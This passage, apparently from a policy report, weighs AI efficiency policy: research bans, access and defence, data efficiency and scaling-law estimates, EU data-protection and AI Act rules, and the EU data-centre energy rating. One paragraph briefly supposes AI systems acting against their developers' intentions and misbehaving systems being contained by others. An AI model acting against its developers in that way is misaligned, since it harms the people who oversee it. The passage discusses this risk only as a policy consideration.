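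*Why a research ban?*, a page on the book's website, answers the objection. It says that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, but argues that a ban on publishing them would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. Another reply, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, compares the ban to the one on chemical weapons and argues that prohibiting one more technology would not make a society totalitarian. The comparison is weak on one point, because chemical weapons have few peaceful uses, while a method that halves the cost of training helps a hospital as much as it helps an attacker.

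Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development is more politically dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might gain unrivalled economic and military power. They also propose safeguards to prevent abuse of the treaty's surveillance powers, such as narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. But under the draft treaty, the council that decides which research the rest of the world may do would at first include only the two countries with the most advanced AI.

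The treaty's economic cost is hard to estimate, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the United States' technological lead. People could still use existing models, and the technical body could exempt areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles from the limits. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* also concedes that limits on innovation would delay benefits as well as risks, but judges that some slowdown is probably worth accepting.

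The treaty could raise or lower electricity use. A broad ban would give up further savings like those Google got from better models. But the treaty would also stop the largest training runs and let the council limit yearly production of AI chips. A strict production limit could lower total electricity use even if neither chips nor answers became more efficient. Someone concerned only with the environment would find the limit on chips attractive but see no sense in banning efficient ones.

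### Spreading power and strengthening defence

If training a capable model stays expensive, a few companies and governments will control who can use it and for what. Fogelson and colleagues point out that these companies and governments could dictate terms, block uses they dislike for private reasons, and charge high prices. Cheaper training weakens their control. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups, whose interests are broader, to find uses for AI that companies would neglect. Smaller companies have already built models for finance and programming that beat larger general-purpose models at those tasks.

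Efficiency spreads power only if others can access the methods. A secret technique that halves training costs strengthens its owner but doesn't help a university. Even a published technique may help the leaders more if its benefits grow with scale. The argument about power therefore supports open research on methods that work at small budgets. A government that restricted publication while leading companies kept developing models in secret would concentrate power further. The draft treaty avoids this by stopping the leading companies as well.

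The other argument for letting efficiency improve is that it can help defenders. The leaders normally discover a dangerous capability before others can reproduce it, and Pilz and colleagues suggest using the interval to prepare. A company with the best model could find and repair vulnerabilities in widely used software before weaker models could exploit them. Even when everyone's models are equally good, the company with more inference compute can run more copies. Faster progress gives defenders better tools but shortens the interval, which in the example above falls from 4.2 years at 3× a year to 1.1 years at 60×.

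Some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. A very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. Scher and colleagues add that even where defence wins in the end, there may be a dangerous period before it catches up. Attackers and defenders also use different skills, and a method might improve finding vulnerabilities more than repairing them, or the reverse. It is therefore hard to generalise about which side gains from cheaper AI, though the argument that defenders gain is more convincing for software than for biology.

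The spread of capable models would also change the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions. If a single misbehaving system could cause a catastrophe, every additional developer adds to the danger, because the outcome depends on the least careful one. But if many well-behaved systems could contain a few bad ones, developers' average level of care matters more, and wide access might even reduce the risk. Fogelson and colleagues leave open which of these is true.

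### Which efficiency gains affect risk?

A government that wants to save electricity without making dangerous models easier to train can compare efficiency gains by how much sooner each would let small actors train a given model. If methods otherwise improve 3× a year, a single improvement that cuts the cost of training by a factor of *g* lets a small actor train the model log *g* ÷ log 3 years sooner. The table is based on electricity making up 10% of the cost of a training run.

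| Improvement | Fall in the cost of training | Access comes sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Better cooling and power supply (PUE from 1.5 to 1.1) | about 3% | 9 days |
| Chips that use half the electricity at the same price | about 4 to 5% | roughly two weeks |
| Compute at half the price | 50% | 7.6 months |
| A training method that needs a tenth of the FLOP | 90% | 2.1 years |

Governments can therefore promote better cooling without much concern for safety. Energy-saving chips are nearly as harmless, unless a government is relying on power consumption to find hidden data centres. Cheaper compute and better training methods are the gains that matter for access, and they also bring the largest commercial rewards.

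More efficient inference doesn't fit the table. On its own, it leaves the cost of training mostly unchanged, and for ordinary chatbots it mainly saves money and electricity. But if a dangerous model is stolen, more efficient inference lets the thief run it on fewer chips or run more copies at once. It also makes automated AI research cheaper, which may lead to better training methods.

Distributed training is even harder to judge by the compute it saves. It may save none, but it lets a developer combine many small clusters that inspectors would ignore individually. Slowing efficiency gains would also do little to keep dangerous people from obtaining specialised biological models, since some of these models never needed a large cluster.

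## Can policy make AI need less data, and what would that change?

Specialised biological models are often short of data rather than compute, because a single measurement can require a laboratory experiment. Developers of large language models have begun to face a data shortage too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3%, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. Better data efficiency would ease both shortages. It might also protect privacy if companies responded by collecting less data, but they might not.

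### Three models of data efficiency

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, describe a machine-learning system by a function *f*, where *f*(*d*) is its performance after training on an amount of data *d*. They assume that more data always improves performance and that, beyond some point, each extra example helps less than the one before. Better data efficiency replaces *f*(*d*) with one of these:

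- *f*(*d* + *c*). Everyone gains the equivalent of *c* extra examples. This fits simulated data, and transfer learning, where a model learns from one data set and applies the result to another task.
- *f*(*a* × *d*), with *a* above 1. Every example becomes worth *a* examples. Better sensors might achieve this, as might active learning, in which the system picks the examples that would teach it most.
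- *f*(*g*(*d*)), where *g* is any continuous, increasing function with *g*(*d*) > *d*. This general form includes the other two.

All three produce the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues later described for compute, but they divide the gains differently. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans and a company has a million. A method that adds the equivalent of 10,000 scans multiplies the hospital's effective data by 11 and the company's by 1.01. A method that makes each scan as useful as ten gives both a tenfold gain, so the company still has a thousand times as much effective data as the hospital. A government that wants to help organisations with little data should therefore prefer methods of the first kind, such as shared simulators and pre-trained models.

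The models also imply different values for one more example, which matters for data markets and surveillance. In the additive model, the value falls as efficiency improves, because everyone has moved further along a curve of diminishing returns. In the multiplicative model, each new example counts *a* times, so its value becomes *a* × *f*′(*a* × *d*). Tucker and colleagues think this value rises with efficiency, but whether it does depends on the shape of *f*. A fourfold gain in efficiency doubles the value if performance grows as the square root of the data, but leaves it unchanged if performance grows as the logarithm. A language model's loss falls roughly as a small negative power of the data, so the value drops. With an exponent of 0.28, a fivefold gain makes an extra token worth about 36% less.

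If extra data becomes more valuable, companies will pay more for it. They might hire doctors or lawyers to label it, and may start collecting kinds that were not worth the cost before. Collecting more could mean more surveillance, although companies could also afford to collect data more carefully. If extra data becomes less valuable, companies will build fewer new tracking systems but probably keep the ones they have. Privacy can still suffer, because a better system infers more from the same records. For example, a shop might need fewer purchases to work out that a customer is pregnant. The shop also has more reason to resist requests to delete its existing records, because they are worth more in total.

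Tucker and colleagues think that reducing AI's need for data would help small companies catch up with larger ones in some cases but not others. A method that raises user engagement by 5% earns far more for a company with a billion users than for one with a million. Where the best product takes the whole market, an improvement available to every company leaves the same one in the lead. And if a product only sells above some level of performance, as with self-driving cars, the improvement may let only the largest company reach that level.

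The net effect on misuse again depends on how much defenders gain. Deepfakes that needed thousands of hours of video of their target would threaten few people, but by 2019 a system could make one from 32 frames. A less obvious safety risk is that smaller data sets contain fewer rare cases, so developers may release systems that fail in unusual conditions. But human feedback is expensive data, and methods that learn more from it would make AI systems cheaper to supervise.

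### Trading data for compute

Tucker and colleagues' models leave out the cost of computation, which can partly replace data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper behind the Chinchilla model, fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 ÷ *D*⁰·²⁸

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so the second term is 0.0835 and the third is 0.163. Halving the data multiplies the third term by 2⁰·²⁸, or 1.21, which adds about 0.035 to the loss. To offset this, the second term has to fall from 0.0835 to 0.0485, which requires a model 4.9 times as large, with about 345 billion parameters. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so it rises by a factor of 4.9 ÷ 2, or about 2.5.

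These numbers are sensitive to the fit, which other researchers dispute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and found that the published constants described it badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. Here is the same halving with each set of constants:

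| Constants | Model size | Training compute | Least data that could reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 4.9× | 2.5× | 320 billion tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 3.8× | 1.9× | 270 billion tokens |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.4× | 1.2× | 190 billion tokens |

The last column assumes an infinitely large model. The third row is the most credible, because it agrees with the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues found by two other methods and used for Chinchilla. The published constants imply a ratio of about 70.

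Even in the third row, each answer takes 2.4 times as much compute, since inference compute grows with the number of parameters. After the larger model has processed about 640 billion tokens, its extra inference compute exceeds its extra training compute. A service that writes a billion 500-token answers a day would reach that total in under two days.

Developers have good reason to train on more data. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, doubling the data lets a model about 42% smaller perform equally well, for 17% more training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent models use 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. A policy that made developers use less data could therefore lead them to build larger models, which need more electricity for each answer.

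A developer short of text can repeat what it has, which costs less than training a larger model. The calculation above assumes that the model sees every token once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit shrinks quickly. A developer who loses half its text can therefore train on the rest twice, with the same model and about the same compute. A policy that removed up to three quarters of the text might then have little effect on the model's performance, provided that the developer had not already been repeating it.

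That won't hold for every kind of text, because *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect of repetition depends strongly on the domain. Past the first few passes, larger models also help less than Hoffmann and colleagues' equation suggests. The equation implies that scarce data adds the same loss to a model of any size, but Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on repeated text and found that this added loss grows with model size, as they report in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*.

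### Training on limited data

Kim and colleagues tested how much a developer with unlimited compute could gain from a fixed 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, repeating the text more times or using larger models eventually made the results worse, because the models memorised the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then raised weight decay, which discourages memorisation by shrinking the model's weights during training, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling.

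An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models performed as well as the usual method with 3.75 times as much data. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. Training the five models took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if each made 16 passes over the 200 million tokens, as the researchers' rule for ensembles implies. That is roughly 10,000 times the computation that Chinchilla's ratio would assign to that much data. Running an ensemble also takes a lot of computation, but distillation removes most of this burden. A single 300-million-parameter model trained on the output of eight others of the same size kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

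The same paper reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency for mathematics. Eight copies of a small Llama model, trained further on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one copy trained on 73 billion averaged 39.2%. The comparison favors the new method because the single copy used the original training settings. Better settings and repeating the data alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, but nobody tried them on the full 73 billion.

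Synthetic data is another way to get more from the same text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. A 300-million-parameter model trained on the originals and the rewrites did as well as the baseline would with 1.48 times as much real text. Splitting each document and inserting machine-written explanations of how one part leads to the next raised this figure to 1.80. The rewriting model was itself trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from that additional data. The researchers argue that this does not explain the whole gain, but they did not train a rewriter from scratch on the same small corpus.

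Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained their rewriters to stay faithful to the source and to focus on what the main model had not yet learned. The main models had 400 million to 2 billion parameters and were given a tenth of the text that Chinchilla's ratio recommends. Rewriting yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition. The two larger models beat models trained on the same amount of fresh human text. Part of that advantage may come from format, since some rewrites turn passages into questions and answers, which resemble the tests. Outside models again helped, this time by judging whether the rewrites were faithful.

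Smaller changes to training have also saved data. Xu and colleagues trained a model on two copies of each passage, one with random words hidden, which worked as well as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes a brief first stage of training on artificial sequences that are not language. This stage saved a 3-billion-parameter model at least 21 billion tokens, in a study that trained models on up to 100 billion tokens. This is the best evidence that such savings persist beyond very small experiments, though frontier models train on trillions of tokens.

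Data selection mostly saves compute. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that a German language model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of carefully filtered and repeated text, beat one with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of randomly sampled text. The smaller model took about 30% less training compute. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough compute, the unfiltered collection gives the best results. Filtering helps when a developer has more text than it has the compute to train on. The developer must still collect the full pool first, so filtering does little to protect the privacy of people whose data it gathers and then discards.

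### Does the law reward needing less?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. This duty, called data minimisation, could reward efficiency directly. If a developer can reach the same result with a fifth of the records, the rest are no longer necessary, so the rule becomes stricter without new legislation. A regulator could apply this reasoning today to a system with a fixed target, such as detecting a certain share of fraudulent payments.

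A rule that limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose works poorly for a general-purpose model. If the purpose is to build the best model possible and more data nearly always helps, the developer can argue that all of it is necessary. A developer can also comply by removing names and other personal details from the text, and still train on just as much of it.

A pending reform may weaken the incentive further. Companies can rely on a *legitimate interest* to process personal data without consent. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), they must define a lawful interest and show that the processing is necessary for it and that people's rights do not override it. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, processing for the development and operation of AI "may be carried out for a legitimate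 interest". The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes this wording from a September draft. The Council, which represents the member states, approved its version on 21 October 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position.

The privacy group noyb says the clause would make AI processing generally lawful. The September draft is milder than that, because it still refers to the existing test. European Law Blog objects more narrowly that legislators would settle in advance part of what each company now has to prove. The German article *DSGVO-Lockerung* (2026) points out that data minimisation would remain a duty. Another of the Council's changes may matter more for efficiency, because it would narrow the definition of personal data.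 Many records filed under a user ID or similar pseudonym would then fall outside the GDPR and its minimisation duty.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary describes where the data came from but gives its size only in broad bands, so a developer that halved its data might still report the same band. The requirement doesn't limit access to data or reward developers for using less. Developers that became more data-efficient would still have to publish a summary, but the summaries would be less useful if developers heavily rewrote their training text, because a list of websites reveals little about a corpus in which some pages appear once and others in 32 versions.

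Copyright opt-outs do limit access to text. Under a 2019 EU directive, companies may copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right, and the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Scarcer text gives developers a reason to use it better, though probably a weak one. If opt-outs removed a tenth of Chinchilla's training text, the formulas above imply that a model 11 to 19% larger would make up for it, and repeating some of the remaining text would take less compute than that. The loss could matter more than this estimate suggests if the owners who opt out publish the best text.

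Better data efficiency would weaken most data owners' bargaining position, because each extra token would be worth less to developers. Owners of rare data, such as specialised medical records or a small language's newspapers, might keep their leverage. Opt-outs favour large companies, which can pay for licences or for the compute to make up for missing text.

Restrictions on hazardous biological data have the opposite aim from efficiency policy, because they limit a capability by withholding the data needed to develop it. Some proposals would restrict access to the most dangerous records, such as measurements of how particular mutations change a virus's ability to spread. Some developers already exclude hazardous data voluntarily. The team behind Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

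Suppose a model needs 10,000 such measurements to become dangerous, and 2,000 are public. A method that learns as much from one measurement as earlier methods did from five would remove the protection. Transfer learning from harmless viruses would also remove it if it added the equivalent of 8,000 measurements. A government could not easily discourage these methods, because they would also help researchers who study rare diseases and have few patients to learn from. It could slow the loss of protection by restricting the most informative records, regardless of the data set's size, and by reviewing the list whenever a new method learns from fewer examples. Records that are already public are much harder to protect, because anyone may have kept a copy.

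## What can reporting duties, labels and minimum standards achieve?

Data centres are the easiest layer of AI to regulate because they stay in one place and draw power through a metered connection, whereas anyone can copy a data set in minutes. The European Union has started with them and is proceeding in three steps: a duty to report, a public rating, and minimum standards. So far only the duty to report is in force.

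### The duty to report

Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report every year to a European database on energy and sustainability, computing equipment and data traffic. Data for the previous calendar year are due by 15 May, according to EUDCA, the industry's European trade association. The threshold is low for AI, since 400 leading chips would reach it at the 1.25 kilowatts per chip implied by the 2023 cluster described earlier.

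About 770 facilities took part in the first round of reporting, roughly 36% of the more than 2,000 that should have, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), as cited in IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. No member state supplied full information, according to Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data. One likely reason is colocation, in which a landlord runs the building and tenants own the servers. The landlord can read the electricity meter but may know little about the machines.

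The gaps also affect the rating because the European Commission based its grades partly on the first round of data, as it explains in its draft *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), published in March. Nobody knows how the missing sites perform. If they perform worse than the ones that reported, the grades are stricter than the Commission intended, and a site with a middling grade may be better than most.

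### The A-to-G rating

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), published on 21 September, sets out the rating. By 15 August 2027, the database will start automatically generating a label for each centre that has submitted its data. Smaller and unfinished centres can join voluntarily, with unfinished ones using the values their designers expect.

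The label grades sites from A to G on two indicators. PUE is the ratio of a building's total energy use to that of its computing equipment, and water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water a site takes in per unit of energy its computing equipment uses. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), an A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less and a WUE of 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour or less. A site gets a G if its PUE is above 1.9 or its WUE above 1.0. The label also shows, without a grade, where the electricity comes from, whether the site provides services to the grid, and whether it is ready to reuse its waste heat.

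A site can do very well on one grade and very badly on the other. Google's figures for its median Gemini prompt imply a PUE of about 1.09 and water use of about 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour. A site that matched both would get an A for energy and a G for water, unless much of its water was not freshwater. Dry cooling would improve the water grade but might worsen the energy grade. Alongside every label, the Commission will publish a document explaining this trade-off and how climate, size and age affect PUE.

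The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, criticised the EU's data centre rating scheme on the day it appeared, in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Its objection that the scheme overlooks geography is reasonable if the label is meant to judge how well an operator runs a site, because cooling takes less electricity in Finland than in Greece, where the air is warmer. The objection is weaker if customers or planners use the label to decide where computing should take place, because a warm site uses extra electricity even if the operator is not to blame.

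Energy sources were the most politically contentious part of the scheme. The Commission had planned to present it in June but delayed it after ten member states, including France and Italy, demanded recognition for nuclear power, according to Techzine's *EU data center sustainability label delayed over nuclear controversy*. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) describes the addition of indicators for nuclear electricity as the main change in the final text.

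The use of certificates is also disputed. A centre that runs on gas power at night can buy certificates for solar power generated at noon and count them towards its yearly total. IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) describes this as a way for fossil-fuelled centres to earn high ratings. But the letter grades depend only on PUE and WUE, so a centre could run entirely on coal and get an A for energy without buying any certificates. Certificates matter for the label's separate account of energy sources, which distinguishes them from on-site generation and long-term purchase contracts. This helps readers who know the difference.

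The label does not include a data centre's total electricity use, so a site could triple its consumption and keep its A rating. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) notes that the scheme does not make this total public and that other data on individual centres remain confidential. iEnergeia.gr's *Ευρωβουλευτές ΠΑΣΟΚ προς Κομισιόν* reports that four Greek members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission whether it will publish each facility's capacity and its energy and water use.

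Their question is not a formal objection. Parliament and the Council cannot amend the regulation, but they have two months to object to it and can extend that period by another two. Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) described the scrutiny as still under way on 9 November and mentioned no objection from either body.

If the regulation survives, the accuracy of its labels will depend on the operators' own data. Member states get time to check the submissions before the database issues the labels. Operators cannot challenge a rating afterwards, and the first review, due by the end of 2028, may consider certification or audits. Until then, small choices in measurement can move a site from one grade to another. Suppose a building uses 130 units of energy, and a meter near the main power supply records 100 of them going to the computers. If 4 of those 100 are lost in the wiring,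 a meter at the machines themselves records 96, and PUE rises from 1.30 to 1.35 although the building uses the same amount of energy. The new regulation moves the measurement closer to the machines, so some sites will appear to become less efficient in 2027.

### Minimum standards

Minimum standards would oblige a G-rated centre to improve, which a label does not. The Commission opened a consultation on such standards the same day, and it runs until 14 December 2026. It asks which indicators the standards should use and whether they should cover existing centres or only new ones. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a Commission page, says a legislative proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027. IO+ expects the standards to be binding by then, which is too early if the Commission is only proposing them. The supporting study is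 due to run for 24 months from early 2026, so the proposal may appear before the study ends.

Under possible limits reported by IO+, existing centres would need a PUE below 1.5 by 2030, and new centres would need one below 1.3 by design and below 1.4 within three years of operation. The two limits for new centres allow for the fact that centres usually open partly empty, which raises their PUE. For example, if a centre's overhead is 10 units of energy plus 0.2 for each unit its computers use, its PUE is 1.3 when they use 100 units and 1.45 when they use 40.

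Several countries already have their own limits or targets. According to National Law Review, Germany and China have minimum standards for new data centres. eu-LISA, an EU agency that runs large databases for border control and policing, describes China's grades in a report on data-centre efficiency.

| Place | PUE rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Below 1.5 for existing centres by 2030; below 1.3 by design for new ones | Possible limits, under consultation |
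| Germany | 1.2 for centres that open from July 2026, within two years of opening; 1.5 for older ones from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030 | Binding under the Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023 |
| Netherlands | 1.2 for new centres | Binding, according to IO+ |
| China | 1.5, with better grades at 1.3 and 1.2 | National standard GB 40879-2021 |
| Singapore | 1.3 at full load for all centres within ten years | Target in the government's 2024 roadmap |
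| Australia | One to six stars under NABERS, a government-run scheme for buildings | Voluntary, though public buyers use the stars |
| United Kingdom | 1.3 or better for strategic centres | Proposed in the autumn 2026 budget |

The British entry comes from the market research company DC Byte (2026), which describes it as a value the government desires and does not call it a legal limit. The numbers are not fully comparable, since Singapore's figure is for a full data centre, and a full centre nearly always has a lower PUE than a half-empty one. Singapore is also hot all year, so 1.3 is harder to reach there than in Germany. Even so, the possible EU limits look lenient. They would change little for new centres in Germany or the Netherlands, and operators elsewhere often build large sites with a PUE of 1.3 or lower even when no law requires it.

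The effect on total electricity use would be modest. The Commission's March draft puts Europe's average PUE at 1.6 and says the best available technology could bring it to 1.2, which would save 25% of the electricity. According to IEA figures the Commission cites, EU data centres used 68 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and will use 114 TWh in 2030. If the projection is based on an average PUE of 1.6 and every centre reached 1.2, they would use about 86 TWh in 2030, still a quarter more than in 2024.

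The possible limits would save less. Suppose the computing done in 2024 moved from a PUE of 1.6 to 1.5, and all the growth since then ran at 1.4 instead of 1.6. The total in 2030 would be about 104 TWh, a saving of 9%. The real saving would be smaller, because the projection probably already includes some improvement and many new centres would meet the limit anyway.

### A top-rated building with wasteful machines

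A building can earn an A while the machines inside it waste most of their electricity. Supercomputers show this most clearly because their operators publish both speed and power use. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) compares several of them. Aurora in Illinois and JUPITER in Germany each sustain about 10¹⁸ operations per second, but Aurora draws 38.7 megawatts and JUPITER 15.9. If Aurora were in a building with a perfect PUE of 1, its site would get an A and use 38.7 megawatts. JUPITER's site would use 30.2 megawatts for the same amount of computing, even with a PUE of 1.9, which is close to a G.

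Models can differ in energy use by more than chips do. In the earlier example, an older model used about 1,100 joules per completed task and a newer reasoning model about 5,600. If those figures cover the computing equipment alone, the newer model would use about 6,400 joules per task in a building with a PUE of 1.15, and the older one about 2,100 in a building with a PUE of 1.9. Those two PUEs are the limits for label classes A and G, and they differ by a factor of only 1.65, whereas Google attributed a 23-fold saving in one year to better models.

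A site's grade can even fall when its machines become more efficient. In the first section's example, machines that used half the energy raised the site's PUE from 1.2 to 1.3. That site would drop from B to C under the classes in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), which accompanied the March draft. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment, and the final label still grades only energy overhead and water.

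Australia's NABERS has a separate rating for IT equipment, which compares electricity use with processing and storage capacity. This would expose an old server that can do little work for the electricity it uses, but not a new one that runs an oversized model, because the rating measures capacity rather than useful results.

### What the AI Act asks about models

The EU regulates the energy use of models much more lightly, under a different law, the AI Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

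An estimate of energy use based on training compute can be very rough. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on chips that draw 700 watts each and peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The chips use 3.9 gigawatt-hours if they run at half their peak speed, and 6.5 if they run at 30% of it. Measured energy would also be more useful for safety. A regulator could compare it with the training compute that a developer declares, and ask questions if the two were inconsistent. It could not check the declared compute against an energy figure that the developer had calculated from that same compute.

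The annex does not mention inference. It lists energy alongside details of the model's development, so providers can read the energy item as covering training only. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 fills part of the gap. Its documentation form asks for training energy in megawatt-hours and, for inference, the computation for a sample task in FLOP. The inference figure gives little indication of how much electricity a service uses and does not show how many tasks people run.

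A popular model can soon use more electricity answering queries than it used in training. A service that writes a billion answers of 500 tokens a day, at one joule per token, uses about 139 megawatt-hours a day. In about 28 days, it uses as much electricity as the 3.9 gigawatt-hour training run. Annex XI does not clearly require the provider to record this use. Customers who build products on the model also have no right to the training figure, because Annex XII, which lists the information they must receive, does not include energy.

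The AI part of the Digital Omnibus mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems, and the Commission's proposal for it did not change Annex XI. The AI Act offers ways to tighten the rules without a new law. Article 53 lets the Commission set methods for measuring energy and compute so that providers' figures are comparable. Article 40 requires the Commission to request technical standards on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes on environmental impact, including the efficient use of AI. None of these provisions limits how much energy a model may consume.

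### Rating the models themselves

An energy rating for AI models already exists, though no law requires it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, launched the AI Energy Score with Salesforce and other partners in February 2025. Testers run each model on 1,000 queries for one task, such as summarising text or creating images, using the same type of accelerator chip. They measure the energy the chips use and give the model one to five stars relative to other models on that task.

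This is a fairer comparison of models than the building label provides, because the hardware and the task are held constant. In a later round of tests, turning on reasoning increased energy use about 30-fold on average. But the score covers only the accelerators, and a laboratory test lacks the large batches of a real service. The stars also do not reflect the quality of the answers, so a tiny model that gets most questions wrong can earn a better rating than a larger one that gets them right.

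Owners of closed models also have little reason to take part, since the result could embarrass them or reveal something about a model's size. A mandatory rating could solve this, but regulators would first have to choose the tasks, and developers could then tune their models to be brief on those tasks. The building label avoids most of these problems because everyone agrees on what a kilowatt-hour of cooling is, but for the same reason it captures little of AI's efficiency.

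### Do labels and standards change behaviour?

Decades of experience with household appliances suggest that labels can work, though less reliably than standards. In an online experiment by the economists Lucas Davis and Gilbert Metcalf, Americans chose between air conditioners with labels showing running costs based on either national averages or costs in their own state. The local labels did not increase overall spending on efficiency, but people in hot states with expensive electricity spent more and people elsewhere spent less, which is a better result for the same money. A data-centre label might also benefit from local information, particularly about water, because a litre saved in a dry district is worth more. The regulation requires operators to report how their water use relates to local water stress, but the WUE grade has the same limits everywhere.

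Information alone often has no effect. Hunt Allcott and Richard Sweeney worked with a large American retailer whose sales staff told some callers about the savings from efficient water heaters. This had no measurable effect on what people bought, but a large rebate combined with a bonus for the sales staff substantially raised the share of efficient heaters sold.

Manufacturers, like buyers, respond to labels, designing products to just meet the threshold. Sébastien Houde found that refrigerator makers clustered their models at the minimum level needed for the US government's Energy Star certificate. The EU's grades create the same incentive. The operator of a site with a PUE of 1.17 has a reason to reach the 1.15 threshold, and might do so by using more water, while a site at 1.10 would not improve its grade by lowering its PUE further.

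Minimum standards have a stronger record. A new American refrigerator used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year in the early 1970s and uses about 500 today, although it is larger. Some of this improvement would have happened without regulation. A 2021 review by the IEA and its research programme on efficient equipment estimated that appliances covered by standards and labels improved two to three times as fast as the underlying technology. Refrigerators are an easy case, however, because they have done the same job for fifty years and few households respond to lower running costs by using many more of them.

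Data-centre operators also differ from households in that they already watch their electricity bills. At a site whose machines draw 100 megawatts, lowering PUE by 0.1 saves about 7 million dollars a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator who ignores that saving is unlikely to act because of a rating published online. The label should matter more in colocation, where the landlord often passes the electricity bill on to tenants who could not previously compare buildings. It could also matter if other laws refer to it. The March draft says the EU will use the rating in future legislation such as the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is still under negotiation. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* reports that the members leading Parliament's work on that act want new data centres to meet sustainability targets.

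The closest precedents for the EU's label are probably the American city laws that make owners of large buildings disclose the buildings' energy use. Karen Palmer and Margaret Walls, economists at Resources for the Future, found that utility bills in office buildings fell by about 3% after such laws took effect. If the label had the same effect on every data centre in the EU, it would save about 3.4 TWh in 2030, or roughly five months of the growth the IEA expects.

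## Can taxes, permits and public money make developers more efficient?

Unlike labels and minimum standards, taxes and tradable permits raise the price of computing, so a developer saves more money by using less of it. Grants and free computing time support research that may produce better methods. Additionality is a concern for all of these policies, because developers already cut costs for commercial reasons and a government can easily pay for savings that would have happened anyway.

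### What to charge for

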